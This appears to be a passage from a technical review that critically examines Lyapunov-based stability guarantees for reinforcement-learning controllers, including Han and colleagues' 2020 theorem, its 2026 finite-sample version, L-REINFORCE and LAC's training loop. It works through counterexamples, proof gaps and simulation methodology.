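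Stating the theorem for probability distributions in general, and not only for densities, removes the contradiction, because the stationary distribution can then put all of its probability on the target. If L is bounded, (E L_{N+1} − E L₀)/N tends to zero as N grows, so a bound on the densities is unnecessary.

This version is correct for bounded, continuous costs, but it is the same as the earlier statement that zero long-run cost implies that the mean cost tends to zero. For x′ = 0.8x without noise, q puts all its probability at zero, so the averaged inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0 for L = |x|, L = x² and any other candidate that meets the bounds.

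A different repair gives L a purpose. Instead of averaging over time, one can require that for every N

E L_N − E L₀ ≤ −α₃ (E c₀ + E c₁ + … + E c_{N−1}),

where E c_t is the mean cost at time t. Since L is never negative, the total expected cost over all time is then at most E L₀/α₃. If the sum of the mean costs is finite, the mean costs must tend to zero. This argument needs neither a stationary distribution nor a bound on the densities.

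For x′ = 0.8x with L = |x|, the cost of a step is 0.8|x| and L falls by 0.2|x|, so the condition holds with α₃ = 0.25. If x starts at 1, the bound on the total cost is 1/0.25 = 4, and the actual total, 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, is also 4.

But the repaired condition is again an infinite list of inequalities, one for each run length instead of one for each state, so runs of limited length cannot check them all. The 2020 theorem avoids this by dividing by N and taking the limit, which gives a single inequality but also removes L from the result.

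### From an average start to every start

The last step of the proof treats a positive density at s₀ as a positive probability of starting there. In a continuous state space, any single state has probability zero, so a few bad starts need not affect the mean.

For example, let x′ = x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, with uniformly distributed starts. After t steps the mean of |x| is 1/(3ᵗ + 1), which tends to zero (0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.036, ...). The start density is ½ everywhere, including at 1 and −1. But a system that starts at either point never moves, so its cost stays at 1.

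The argument supports convergence only from almost every start, meaning that the exceptions together have probability zero. Even this requires the mean cost from each start to have a limit. Han and colleagues consider only a positive or infinite limit, but the mean cost could also keep fluctuating. The repair with summed costs removes this gap. If the total expected cost is finite on average over the starts, it is finite from almost every start, and the mean cost from those starts tends to zero.

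The cubic system is a counterexample to this step of the proof but not to the whole theorem, which assumes a single stationary distribution. The system has more than one because 1, −1 and 0 are all equilibria. The claim about every starting state would hold if the ergodicity assumption were read more strongly, to mean that the state distribution converges to q from each starting state, and if the cost were bounded and continuous with zero mean under q. The mean cost would then tend to zero from every starting state. But the theorem would be assuming most of the convergence that a Lyapunov function is supposed to prove.

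Exceptions of probability zero can matter in practice because starts near them may converge slowly. In the cubic system, a start at 0.999 takes 6 steps to fall below 0.5, and a start at 0.999999 takes 13. No fixed number of steps is enough for every start below 1.

### What stability in mean cost does not rule out

A system can be stable in mean cost from every start in the region and still behave badly along the way. For example, the arm that turns only clockwise meets the definition, even though it takes a long detour when it starts just past the mark.

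In a random system, the mean cost can tend to zero even though individual runs never settle. Suppose the state has two coordinates, x and z, and z starts between 0 and 1. At each step, the next z is z/(1 + z), and the next x is 1 with probability z and 0 otherwise. If z starts at 1, it takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …. Jumps to x = 1 become rarer, and the mean distance from (0, 0) tends to zero. But the jumps are independent and their probabilities 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so with probability one the jumps never stop.

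This system has a single stationary distribution, with all of its probability at (0, 0), and the state distribution converges to it from every start. Both sides of the averaged inequality are 0, so it holds. Yet a state that starts at x = 0 and z = 0.001, very close to the target, eventually jumps to a distance of about 1 from it. The target is not stable in Lyapunov's sense, and no set of states with x = 0 is forward invariant except the target itself.

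Han and colleagues call the set where c_π(s) ≤ b the region of attraction, and write that a trajectory starting in it is surely attracted to the equilibrium. Their definition doesn't guarantee this for individual trajectories, nor does it require a trajectory to stay in the set on its way to the target. Lyapunov's theorem gives an invariant region, but it requires the Lyapunov function to decrease at every state, which an averaged inequality cannot establish.

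Stronger results exist for random systems, but they require stronger conditions. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (2019) gives conditions under which a function V converges to zero exponentially with probability one from any given starting point in a set. One condition is that the system never leaves the set.

### Other versions of the theorem

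The argument appeared in an earlier paper on robustness, and later work has reused it for faster convergence and distributed control. The averaged inequality loses its dependence on L in the same way in all three, though two of them change other parts of the theorem.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, add a disturbance w, such as a push on the robot. Their inequality is

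mean of [L(s′) − L(s)] < mean of [η‖w(s)‖ − (α₃ + 1)c_π(s)],

where η is a positive constant, and it has to hold for every disturbance up to some size. That includes no disturbance at all. With w = 0 the left side is zero under the stationary distribution, so the inequality reads 0 < −(α₃ + 1) × mean cost. The right side is never positive, so no system can satisfy this. Replacing < with ≤ makes the condition possible again and brings back the requirement of zero stationary cost.

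When the disturbance persists, the inequality does give a new bound. The stationary mean cost is at most η/(α₃ + 1) times the mean size of the disturbance, although this bound still doesn't depend on L. But the robustness property that Han and colleagues want to prove compares the total cost with the total disturbance, for disturbances that die away. The long-run mean of such a disturbance is zero, so the averaged inequality doesn't limit the cost it causes before it dies away. The proof also assumes that the densities are below 1, and it again treats a result for the average starting state as if it held for every starting state.

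Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability*, want the system to reach its target as fast as possible as well as settle there. Their inequality is

mean of [L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −k × mean of [L(s) − λL(s′)],

with positive constants k and λ. Their proof states outright that the left side is zero, but they do not discuss what this means for the choice of L. Under the stationary distribution the right side is −k(1 − λ) times the mean of L. For λ below 1, the inequality therefore holds only if the mean of L is zero, and since L is at least a multiple of the cost, the mean cost must be zero too.

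Their algorithm changes k and λ during training to make the constraint stricter. In the theorem, every k above zero and every λ between 0 and 1 gives the same requirement, which does not specify how quickly the cost reaches zero. Wang and colleagues found that these settings affected their results, but those differences must come from how training uses finite data.

They also choose the discounted value function as L, and argue that it is at most a multiple β of the present cost because costs have a maximum. This fails where the present cost is close to zero. In their cart-pole task, the cost is zero at the instant the pole swings through the upright position with the cart at its target position, but the pole will be off target a moment later. The value function is therefore positive at that instant and exceeds β × 0 for every β. Their proof does not assume bounded densities, but it does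 repeat the step that extends the result to every starting state.

In *Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee*, Yao, Han and Yin (2024) divide a large system among several controllers, each with its own function L, and apply the averaged inequality to the sum of these functions. Their example is a simulated chemical plant with two reactors and a separator. The sum is still a function of the whole state, so its mean change under q is zero, as before.

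Their definition of stability covers only the given start distribution, so they drop both the faulty step that extended the result to every start and the claim that step was meant to support. They also don't assume bounded densities. But their dominated convergence step uses an upper bound that changes with time, and the theorem they cite needs a single bound that holds for all times.

Yao and colleagues also say the ergodicity assumption requires that every state can be reached from every other state. This conflicts with their conclusion. Their cost is the squared distance from the reference state, so if the stationary cost is zero, all of q's probability is on that state. A system that starts there therefore stays there with probability one and cannot reach any other.

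Han and colleagues restated the theorem in 2026 as the starting point for a result about finite data. They capped the cost but again set the sampling distribution equal to the stationary distribution.

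## The 2026 finite-sample guarantee

The 2020 theorem averages over infinitely long trajectories, which nobody can collect. An early version of that paper, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control* (2020), so called its guarantee asymptotic "in the number of data points". In 2026 Han and colleagues wrote that their earlier result, like those of Chang and Gao and several others, had relied on infinite data. Their new theorem is meant to use M independent trajectories of T steps each to give a lower bound on the probability that the system is mean square stable.

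The paper appeared in *Automatica*. Han and colleagues say in the abstract that the probability rises with the number and length of the trajectories and converges to certainty. The formulas below come from the preprint, which has the same abstract.

### What the probability refers to

Han and colleagues state their aim as finding a policy for which

P(mean of ‖s_t‖² tends to 0) ≥ δ.

For a fixed policy, stability is not a random event, because the mean of ‖s_t‖² already averages over all the chance events in the system and either tends to zero or does not. The randomness comes from which trajectories the experimenter drew, so the probability in the guarantee is a confidence level, as in a statistical test. If the theorem worked as intended, a policy that is not stable would pass a test on M random trajectories with probability at most 1 − δ.

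Such a test also requires the experimenter to fix the policy and the function L before drawing the trajectories. If an experimenter tests 100 unstable policies, each on fresh data and with a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is above 99 per cent.

### From the sample mean to the infinite mean

The cost in the 2026 paper is the squared distance from the target, capped at a constant c̄, so c(s) = min(‖s‖², c̄). As in 2020, L must lie between α₁c(s) and α₂c(s) at every state. For a transition from s to s′, let

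d = L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c(s),

which is negative when L falls by more than the margin. The 2020 theorem requires the mean of d over the stationary distribution to be at most zero. The 2026 proof tries to infer this from the mean of d over the MT recorded transitions, and has two sources of error to control.

The trajectories stop after T steps, and the system may not have settled into its stationary distribution q by then. Han and colleagues measure how far the state distribution at time t is from q by the L₁ distance, the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. They assume that for some constant γ between 0 and 1 (not the discount factor), the L₁ distances over the first T steps add up to at most 2T^γ, for every T. If γ = 0.5, the average distance over the first 100 steps can be at most 0.2. Other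 finite-sample results often assume that the distance shrinks exponentially, and Han and colleagues present their assumption as weaker.

Since d is never larger in size than b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄, stopping after T steps changes its mean by at most

2b₁T^(γ−1).

The other error comes from having only M trajectories. Han and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. Successive steps of one trajectory are not independent, so they treat each trajectory as a single observation. With b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄, the chance that the sample mean is at least β below its expected value is at most exp(−2Mβ²/b₂²), for any β ≥ 0.

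The theorem combines the two bounds. Suppose that for some ε > 0

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)),

sample mean of d ≤ −ε.

Then, according to the theorem, the system is mean square stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1))/b₂)²).

The margin ε is supposed to cover both errors. The β in Hoeffding's inequality is ε minus the error from finite T.

The condition on T mistakenly uses b₁ where it needs 2b₁, since β cannot be negative. At the shortest T that the theorem allows, ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1) equals −ε. The formula then squares this negative number and gives the same probability as for infinitely long trajectories. Correcting the condition makes the required trajectories longer, which worsens a more serious problem.

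### No data can meet both conditions

As in the 2020 proof, the changes in L along a trajectory cancel except for its last and first values. The sample mean of d is therefore the average over the M trajectories of

[L(s_{T+1}) − L(s₁) + α₃(c(s₁) + … + c(s_T))] / T.

The final L and the costs are never negative, and the initial L is at most α₂c̄. The sample mean therefore cannot be lower than −α₂c̄/T, whatever the policy does. For it to be −ε or less, the trajectories must be short enough:

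T ≤ α₂c̄/ε.

But the theorem also requires T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), and b₁ is larger than α₂c̄ because it includes α₃c̄ as well. No T satisfies both:

- If b₁ ≥ ε, then b₁/ε is at least 1. The exponent 1/(1−γ) is above 1, so raising b₁/ε to it cannot make it smaller. The theorem needs T ≥ b₁/ε, which is more than α₂c̄/ε, the longest length at which the sample mean can be low enough.
- If b₁ < ε, the condition on T is easy to meet. But α₂c̄ is then also below ε, so the sample mean can be low enough only if T is less than 1, and a trajectory has at least one step.

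This calculation uses only the bounds on L and the arithmetic of the sample mean, so it applies to every system and every M. Han and colleagues use the same cancellation later in their paper to derive a learning rule, but do not apply it to the theorem.

The conflict arises even when the controller works perfectly, as in the example x′ = 0.8x. Let L and c both be x², with c̄ = 1, α₃ = 0.1 and all trajectories starting at x = 1. The sample mean of d is −0.071 for T = 10, −0.0072 for T = 100 and −0.00072 for T = 1,000. It approaches zero because L can fall by only 1 in total, and a longer trajectory spreads that fall over more steps. With ε = 0.01, the sample condition holds up to T = 72 and fails for longer trajectories, but the theorem requires more than 110 steps.

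For the Cartpole simulation, Han and colleagues list T = 250, ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and c̄ = 1,000. They do not list α₂, but their L includes the term 0.01c(s), so α₂ is at least 0.01. With α₂ = 0.01, b₁ is 15 and b₁/ε is 150,000, so the theorem requires more than 150,000 steps, while the sample condition allows at most 100,000. Raising α₂ increases both numbers by the same amount, so a gap of at least 50,000 steps remains. The exponent can widen the gap further. With γ = 0.5, the requirement becomes 150,000 squared, or 22.5 billion steps.

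The simulation's 250 steps can satisfy the sample condition if α₂ is large enough, but they are far fewer than the theorem requires. Even if γ were close to zero, the allowance for finite T would be about 2 × 15/250 = 0.12, which is 1,200 times the margin ε meant to cover it.

### Why a sharper error bound would not help

A better estimate of the error from finite T cannot fix the argument. Under the stationary distribution the mean change in L is zero, so the mean of d is α₃ times the stationary mean cost, which is at least zero. If the mean of d over the first T steps is −ε, the two means differ by at least ε. Any correct bound on their difference must therefore be at least ε, which leaves no part of ε to cover the error from having only M trajectories.

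Finite-sample arguments usually work because the true quantity is strictly above or below a threshold, as required, and enough data can make the error smaller than the gap between them. The 2020 inequality leaves no gap, because both sides are exactly zero for a stable system. A negative sample mean shows only that L was lower at the end of the trajectories than at the start.

Even if a reader ignores the conflict, the formula gives a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the published settings, M = 20 and α₂ = 0.01, with infinitely long trajectories. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 94 billion trajectories.

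The probability is below M/(2T²) for any choice of α₂, α₃, c̄ and ε, provided β is not negative. This follows from the formula because the sample condition limits ε to α₂c̄/T. For 20 trajectories of 250 steps, the bound is 0.00016. Longer trajectories lower this bound, contrary to the abstract's claim that they raise the probability.

### An assumption that excludes stable systems

The assumption about how fast the system settles can also fail for a stable system. Suppose x′ = 0.8x starts from a random point between −1 and 1. After any number of steps, the state is still spread over an interval and has probability zero of being exactly zero, while the stationary distribution puts all its probability on zero. The L₁ distance between the two distributions is therefore 2 at every step, however small the interval becomes. Over T steps the distances add up to 2T, which exceeds 2T^γ for every T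 above 1.

The same happens whenever the state has a density at every step and the system is mean square stable. Han and colleagues describe their system by a transition density, so their theorem is about such cases. If the L₁ distances settled as they assume, q would also have a density, so the long-run mean cost would be positive and the system would not be stable. Only a system that lands exactly on its target with positive probability could satisfy the assumption and still be stable.

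A distance that accounts for how far apart two states are would avoid this problem, since the states of x′ = 0.8x do approach zero. Using it would also require L and the cost to change gradually from state to state. But the theorem's conditions would still conflict, because that conflict does not depend on how convergence is measured.

The cap on the cost also weakens the conclusion. Suppose a system at time t is at squared distance t from the target with probability 1/t, and at the target otherwise. The mean capped cost is at most c̄/t, which tends to zero, but the mean squared distance is 1 at every step. Unless the states are bounded, a result about c does not establish mean square stability.

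### What a finite sample can establish

Twenty trajectories are enough to bound the true mean cost at step 250 without a Lyapunov function. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the capped cost gives, with 95 per cent confidence, an upper bound equal to the sample mean plus 0.27c̄. When c̄ is 1,000, the added margin is 274, which is useless for a cart that starts within about a metre of its target. With a cap of 1 the margin is only 0.27, and more trajectories reduce it further. The bound covers only step 250, and extending it to all later steps requires some further fact about the system.

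A sampled guarantee can also allow for a small region of failure. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives such a guarantee for systems described by stochastic differential equations, which model random disturbances in continuous time. It samples random states and requires the certificate's conditions to hold at every one, not just on average. The resulting theorem guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the region where the conditions fail is small. The number of samples needed for a given region size and confidence does not depend on the number of coordinates.

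A finite sample is enough for this kind of claim. For example, if an experimenter fixes L in advance and finds no violation at 1,000 random states, violations occupy less than 0.3 per cent of the region with 95 per cent confidence. The sample would probably miss the narrow gap between 0.5 and 0.5002 in the earlier example, but the claim would still be true. *Training with Hard Constraints* makes its bound on the probability of reaching the target safely conditional on the small leftover region also satisfying the constraints.

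### L-REINFORCE

Han and colleagues also turn the averaged inequality into a learning algorithm, L-REINFORCE. It extends REINFORCE, a classic method from 1992 that runs the current policy and adjusts the probability of each action according to the costs that followed it. To decide how to change the policy, L-REINFORCE needs the gradient of the mean of d over T steps. Because the intermediate values of L cancel, this gradient is the average over trajectories of

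(1/T) × sum over t of ∇log π(a_t|s_t) × [α₃(c(s_{t+1}) + … + c(s_T)) + L(s_{T+1})].

The policy moves in the opposite direction, so actions followed by large costs or by a high final L become less likely. (The paper's theorem omits α₃ from the bracket, though its proof produces it. At α₃ = 0.005, leaving it out would give the costs 200 times as much weight.)

If L is the cost itself and α₃ is 1, the bracket is the sum of the later costs, including the one at step T + 1. This is REINFORCE with one extra step, up to the factor 1/T. Han and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE is a special case of their algorithm and moves the policy towards a stabilising solution. Conversely, L-REINFORCE is REINFORCE with a different weight on the running costs and an additional cost for the final state. A rise or fall in L at any step affects the gradient only through the costs and the final value.

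The Lyapunov function is L(s) = (f(s) − f(0))² + 0.01c(s), the form described earlier. The network f is trained to match a discounted value function, with a discount factor of 0.995 and 10 subtracted from each cost. As in LAC, the network's loss has no term that penalizes L for failing to decrease. The squared term can also make L exceed its upper bound if the state space is unbounded, since f may keep growing after c reaches its cap.

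Each iteration collects M trajectories with the current policy, updates the policy and then updates f. Training stops once some positive α₃ makes the mean of d less than −ε. With T = 250 and ε = 0.0001, a small enough α₃ exists whenever L falls by more than 0.025 on average between the start and the end of a trajectory. A policy can meet this requirement while the pole still swings or the cart still drifts. Checking the requirement after every update also makes it more likely that an unstable policy will pass at some point.

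### The Cartpole test

In the only simulation, the policy must balance a pole on a cart and bring the cart to x = 0. At each step it pushes the cart with a force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons. The cart starts up to 1 metre from its target, and the other three coordinates start within 0.05 of zero. A training episode ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the pole tilts by more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees). Han and colleagues drop this cut-off when they evaluate the trained policies.

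They compare L-REINFORCE with REINFORCE, giving both the same number and length of trajectories and tuning the learning rate for REINFORCE. Plots of the cart's position and the pole's angle over time, from several starting states, show L-REINFORCE bringing the system close to its target. Under REINFORCE, the cart does not settle at x = 0 and the pole keeps oscillating. Han and colleagues plotted trajectories because a policy's total cost does not show whether the system is stable.

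The comparison does not isolate the effect of the Lyapunov function. Han and colleagues trained REINFORCE on the distance from the target and L-REINFORCE on the capped squared distance, so the algorithms differed in their costs as well as in the final term. They do not report how many training runs they made or how often each method succeeded, and do not compare L-REINFORCE with LAC.

The trained policy also cannot be mean square stable in the strict sense, for the same reason as LAC's random policies. Its last layer is a softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero in every state, so random pushes of 10 newtons continue even at the target. A policy that always took its most probable action would avoid these pushes, but it would not be the policy in the theorem.

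A second plot shows the theorem's probability as a surface over M and T. Han and colleagues say the probability rises sharply once T reaches the theorem's minimum. The surface depends on α₂ and the settling exponent γ, but they give neither value; the γ in their list of settings is the discount factor. They also do not report the sample mean of d for the trained policy, or the confidence the theorem gives for the 20 trajectories of 250 steps used in training.

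## What the training loop computes and what the theorem requires

The 2020 theorem is about one fixed policy, one fixed function L and an infinitely long run. LAC changes its policy and critic at every update, and its replay buffer holds short runs by many earlier policies. Even if the theorem had no difficulties of its own, its guarantee would apply to a trained policy only if LAC measured what the theorem asks for. The theorem requires

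mean over μ of [L(s′) − L(s) + α₃c_π(s)] ≤ 0,

where μ is the distribution of states over an infinite run of the current policy. LAC computes

mean over a batch of [L_c(s′, π(s′)) − L_c(s, a) + α₃c].

### Transitions from earlier policies

Han and colleagues call the second expression an unbiased estimate of the first. To explain why L_c(s, a) uses the stored action instead of a new one from the current policy, they say the stored action may add variance but no bias. This is correct if s comes from μ and the current policy chose a, but in general neither is true of samples from a replay buffer.

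Suppose the system is x′ = x + u with cost x², and the current policy does nothing, so the state never moves. An earlier policy used u = −0.5x and filled the buffer with transitions from x to 0.5x. Let the critic predict the current policy's costs exactly, with N = 5. On a stored transition, the cost is x² now and (0.5x)² at each of the next five steps, so L_c(s, a) = 2.25x². Starting from s′ = 0.5x, the cost is (0.5x)² six times, so L_c(s′, π(s′)) = 1.5x². With α₃ = 0.1, the value from one transition is

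1.5x² − 2.25x² + 0.1x² = −0.65x².

The constraint therefore holds on every stored transition, even though the current policy applies no control. On that policy's own transitions L does not change, so the constraint's value is +0.1x², which violates the constraint when x is nonzero. If old and new transitions cover similar states, the constraint's mean value over the buffer stays negative until about 87 per cent of the transitions come from the current policy.

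Using a fresh action in the second term would make the error larger. The stored next state would still come from the old action, while L_c(s, π(s)) is 6x², so the value would become −4.4x².

Old data can also make a good policy fail the check. If the current policy gives x′ = 0.8x but a stored action tripled the distance from zero, the same calculation gives about +0.07x².

LSAC checks each sample separately, but this does not solve the problem. In the do-nothing example, the function x² + 5(x + u)² is never negative, is zero at the target and falls on every stored transition that starts away from the target. It would pass Gill and Constantiescu's proposed check with the margin μ set to zero. Their check uses the current policy's action at s′ but doesn't correct for the policy that chose a.

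MSACL's weights do correct for it, but the cap on them can leave a large error. Suppose an old policy chose action A nine times in ten and action B once, while the current policy chooses them equally often. Uncapped weights of 0.56 for A and 5 for B would give the two actions equal shares. Capping the weights at 1 reduces B's share to one sixth. If L fell by 1 after A and rose by 1.5 after B, the true mean change under the current policy would be +0.25, but the capped average would be −0.35. MSACL penalises its critic at each step rather than averaging changes this way, so the cap gives a violation after B a fifth of the weight it should have.

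Even uncapped weights would correct only the actions along a sequence, not the distribution of its first state.

Sampling fresh trajectories from the current policy, as L-REINFORCE does, solves both problems but requires discarding old data. Han and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that even with fresh trajectories, the sample mean is unbiased only for the first T steps, not for the infinite run.

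### Assumptions about the system

LAC checks neither the assumption that the state distribution converges nor the assumption about starting states. One of Han and colleagues' tasks shows how both can fail. It simulates a network of three genes, with six concentrations as its state, and the policy must make one protein's concentration follow a sine wave with a period of 200.

If the policy succeeds, the concentration keeps rising and falling, so when every episode starts at the same point of the wave, the distribution of the state at time t never converges. Its average over time may still converge, but the proof requires the distribution itself to converge.

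The theorem also requires a positive start density at every state where the cost is at most b. In this task the cost depends on one protein, so even a tiny b allows any concentration of the others. But training starts every concentration between 0 and 5, so a state with another protein at 20 has zero start density. A definition of stability that covers only the given start distribution, such as the one Yao and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

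### What the critic's form does not ensure

The theorem requires α₁c_π(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂c_π(s) at every state. These bounds make L zero exactly where the cost is zero. The lower bound can fail for LAC's critic if all 16 outputs are zero at some state and action away from the target, although Han and colleagues say that the squares in the critic ensure positive definiteness. The gradient of the squares is also zero at that state and action, so the policy gets no signal to move away.

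A perfect fit to the regression target would satisfy the lower bound with α₁ = 1, since a sum of costs is at least as large as its first term. The upper bound can fail where the cost is zero only for an instant, as in Wang and colleagues' cart-pole task. Fitting errors can violate either bound, and LAC does not check for violations.

L-REINFORCE largely solves the problem for tasks where the cost is the squared distance from the target. Its function L(s) = (f(s) − f(0))² + 0.01c(s) satisfies the lower bound at every state with α₁ = 0.01. The network f is piecewise linear, so |f(s) − f(0)| is at most K‖s‖ for some constant K. Where the cost is below its cap, L is therefore at most (K² + 0.01)c. If the states are bounded, the upper bound also holds where the cost is at its cap, provided α₂ is large enough.

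MSACL's penalties push V to lie between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², but only at sampled states. Defining V = ‖x‖²(1 + h(x)), where h is any network with outputs between 0 and 1, would guarantee the same bounds everywhere. LSAC has no lower bound that grows with distance from the target.

### How discounting affects the decrease

On the running robots, LAC fits its critic to a discounted value function with γ = 0.995. Suppose that L is exactly the value function of the current policy. (LAC's target uses the worst next action, so it does not aim for quite this function.) Then

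L(s) = c + γ × mean of L(s′),

and solving for the mean change gives

mean of L(s′) − L(s) = ((1 − γ)L(s) − c)/γ.

This gives the condition from the first section, that L falls only where c exceeds (1 − γ)L(s), and the size of any rise. With γ = 0.99, L = 150 and c = 1, L rises by (1.5 − 1)/0.99, or about 0.5.

The quantity (1 − γ)L(s) is a weighted average of the present cost and all expected later costs, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1. The value function L therefore falls only where the present cost is above this average. A cart that must move away from its target to catch a falling pole can have low cost now and higher costs soon, so L may rise even though the controller is acting correctly.

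A required margin makes the condition stricter. For L to fall by at least α₃c, it can be at most

(1 − γα₃)c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.995 and α₃ = 0.1, this is 180 times the present cost.

A value function can rise even when the system is stable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear systems under controllers that are exactly optimal for a discounted quadratic cost. One example, a system with two coordinates, is stable for every γ above 0.12, but the condition c > (1 − γ)L holds at every state away from the target only when γ is at least 0.97. Between these values, the controller stabilizes the system but its value function is not a Lyapunov function. The paper shows that adding a suitable quadratic term to the value function produces a Lyapunov function whenever the controlled system is stable, but its test for such a term uses the system's matrices, which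 a model-free method does not have.

In the same example, discounting can also cause the optimal controller to make the system unstable. This happens for γ between 0.02 and 0.12, even though the system would settle at the target with no control.

Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, proved semiglobal practical stability for nonlinear systems. This means that for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, the system moves from the set into the neighbourhood and stays there if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The basic result assumes that the inputs are optimal, that the system can be controlled at limited cost, and that the cost can be used to tell whether the state is far from the target. They prove stronger forms of stability under stronger assumptions.

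*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property for random systems. The state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target but may leave it in between.

Neither result applies to LAC, because it looks for any policy that meets its constraints, not an optimal one. Even for methods that seek an optimal policy, raising γ is not a complete solution. *Policy iteration* (2022), which studies the classic algorithm of that name, points out that the known bounds on how far the algorithm's policies can be from optimal grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

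LAC's other target, the sum of costs over N steps, has no discount factor, but it can also rise during a necessary detour. The discount calculation does not apply to POLYC, LSAC and MSACL, because their Lyapunov critics are not value functions.

### Why short episodes are easier to pass

Suppose that all the data are fresh trajectories of T steps from the current policy. The intermediate values of L then cancel on average, and the constraint becomes

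mean cost per step ≤ (L at the start − L at the end)/(α₃T),

with L averaged over the trajectories. If L falls from 100 to 20 over 250 steps and α₃ is 1, a mean cost of 0.32 per step passes. If the episodes last 2,500 steps and L falls by the same amount, the limit is 0.032. The total allowed cost is 80 in both cases, so the experimenter's choice of episode length decides how much cost per step is acceptable.

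At α₃ = 1, an exact critic can pass only if later costs are zero, so it could not produce these figures. At α₃ = 0.1, it can pass even if later costs never reach zero. For example, suppose a controller has a cost of 80.1 at the first step and 0.1 at every later step. With γ = 0.995, the exact value function is 100 at the start and 20 from then on. Over T steps, L falls by 80 and the cost term adds 8 + 0.01T, so the constraint holds for every episode length up to 7,200 steps, although the cost never goes below 0.1. Episodes in LAC's robot tasks last between 200 and 500 steps.

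Ending an episode early can hide the costs that would have followed. In the cart-pole task, Han and colleagues stop the episode when the pole tilts by more than 20 degrees or the cart goes too far from its target. The high costs after that point never enter the buffer, although they would dominate the mean in an infinite run. If half of the episodes end at step 25 and the others last all 250 steps, the failed episodes provide only 9 per cent of the stored transitions.

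The constraint can still be useful for training. If it holds on fresh episodes, their average total cost over the recorded steps is at most the average fall in L divided by α₃.

The policy's gradient is useful even when the inequality establishes little. It moves the policy towards actions with a lower predicted cost at s′, similar to how SAC moves its policy towards actions with a higher predicted reward at s. LAC may therefore learn good controllers for the same reasons as other actor-critic methods, even if the theorem doesn't apply to those controllers.

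### Stopping while everything is still changing

LAC's multiplier λ does not ensure that the constraint holds. Once λ reaches zero, the policy can become more random until the constraint fails again and λ rises. The policy may keep alternating between satisfying and violating the constraint during training.

Han and colleagues report that λ went to zero in every training run, and they take this as a sign of stability. But λ can look like zero on a plot even when many batches violate the constraint. Suppose the batch mean alternates between +0.2 and −0.3, and the learning rate for λ is 0.0003. Then λ alternates between 0.00006 and 0, although half of the batches violate the constraint.

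The algorithm as written stops when the constraint holds, but in practice a batch gives only a noisy estimate of whether it does. Suppose the values in the buffer have a mean of +0.2, so the constraint fails, and a standard deviation of 8. The mean of 256 random transitions then has a standard error of 0.5, and about 34 per cent of the time it will be negative, as if the constraint held.

A larger batch would reduce the sampling noise, but its transitions would still come from the replay buffer. The critic has also been fitted to those transitions, so its errors on them may differ from its errors on new data. Freezing the actor and critic and then collecting new trajectories, as any finite-sample test requires, would avoid these problems, but an averaged condition would still depend on the episode length.

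Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MSACL has no formal stability guarantee, and propose combining it with formal verification.

| What the theorem requires | What LAC uses | Is a fix known? |
|---|---|---|
| States from an infinite run of the current policy | States that earlier policies visited | Partly. Fresh trajectories, as in L-REINFORCE, cover the first T steps |
| Actions that the current policy chose | Stored actions, with a current action only at s′ | Yes, with fresh data. MSACL's capped weights correct only part of the error |
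| A state distribution that converges, and a positive start density wherever c_π(s) ≤ b | No check | Partly. A narrower claim can avoid the condition on starts |
| α₁c_π(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α₂c_π(s) at every state | A non-negative critic fitted to costs | Yes, for squared-distance costs and bounded states, through the critic's form. MSACL's penalties act only at samples |
| A mean fall in L of at least α₃ times the mean cost | A critic whose target may rise where the present cost is low | Partly. POLYC, LSAC and MSACL train the critic on the decrease itself, but only at samples |
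| An infinite run | Episodes of a few hundred steps | Not for the averaged condition. A decrease at every state would remove the dependence on length |
| One fixed policy and one fixed L | A noisy batch mean while both are changing | Yes. Freeze both and test on new data |

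## Simulation experiments

The 2020 theorem does not cover the controllers that LAC trains, so evidence of their stability has to come from running them. Han and colleagues ran them in simulation, and the POLYC, LSAC and MSACL papers report simulations of their own controllers. The usual baselines are SAC and PPO, which have no Lyapunov critic.

Simulation results vary with the random seed used in training and the state from which each trial starts. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the actions the policy tries, so measuring how reliably an algorithm learns requires training it repeatedly with different seeds. Running one trained policy from many starting states measures only how reliably that policy works.

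### Reaching the target

Han and colleagues trained LAC on seven tasks. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart with up to 20 newtons to balance a pole and bring the cart to a set position. In HalfCheetah (two legs), Minitaur (four legs) and Swimmer (a jointed snake), a simulated robot has to move at 1 metre per second. In FetchReach, a robot arm moves its gripper to a random point. In GRN and CompGRN, the policy controls a network of three or four genes so that one protein follows a reference signal.

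Han and colleagues used SAC and SPPO as baselines. SPPO is a version of PPO that uses a Lyapunov function to keep an expected cost under a limit, and they adapted it to these tasks. For CartPole they added a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller derived from a linear model of the system. They trained each learning algorithm ten times per task.

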